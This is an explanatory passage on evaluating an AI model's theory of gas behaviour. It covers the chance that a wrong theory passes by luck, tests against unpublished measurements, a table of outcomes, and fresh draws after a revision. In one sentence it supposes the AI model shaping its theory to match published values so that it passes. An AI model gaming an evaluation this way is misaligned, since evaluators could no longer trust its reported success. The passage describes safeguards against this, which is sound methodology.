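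Suppose a wrong theory fitted to the first two values could give anything from −100 to −300 at 100 kelvins, with equal probability. If the evaluators accept a prediction within 5 of the measurement, one in 20 such theories will pass by luck. The chance is higher if the AI model chose the form of its theory to match the published values. The evaluators could prevent such matching by asking a laboratory to measure a gas at a temperature missing from the published tables.

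Suppose nobody has measured how fast heat crosses a very narrow argon-filled gap, and the unfamiliar theory predicts a rate 3 per cent higher than the accepted theory implies. An experiment with a standard error of 0.5 per cent could decide between them.

| Outcome | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The independent calculations disagree | There is no result yet, and someone has to find the error |
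| A limit is wrong | This version of the theory, with its mapping, is wrong |
| The limits are right but B at 100 kelvins is wrong | The theory may be useful for thin gases, but it is wrong about how gases depart from the gas law |
| Only the new prediction is wrong | The theory summarises known gases well but fails in narrow gaps |
| Everything is right | The theory's equations are better than the accepted ones in narrow gaps, but another theory with the same equations might have no links |

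If the theory fails at 100 kelvins, the producer may revise it and try again. The revised theory needs a new random draw, because the value at 100 kelvins has influenced it. The evaluators should also count the failed version among the candidates the generator has tried.
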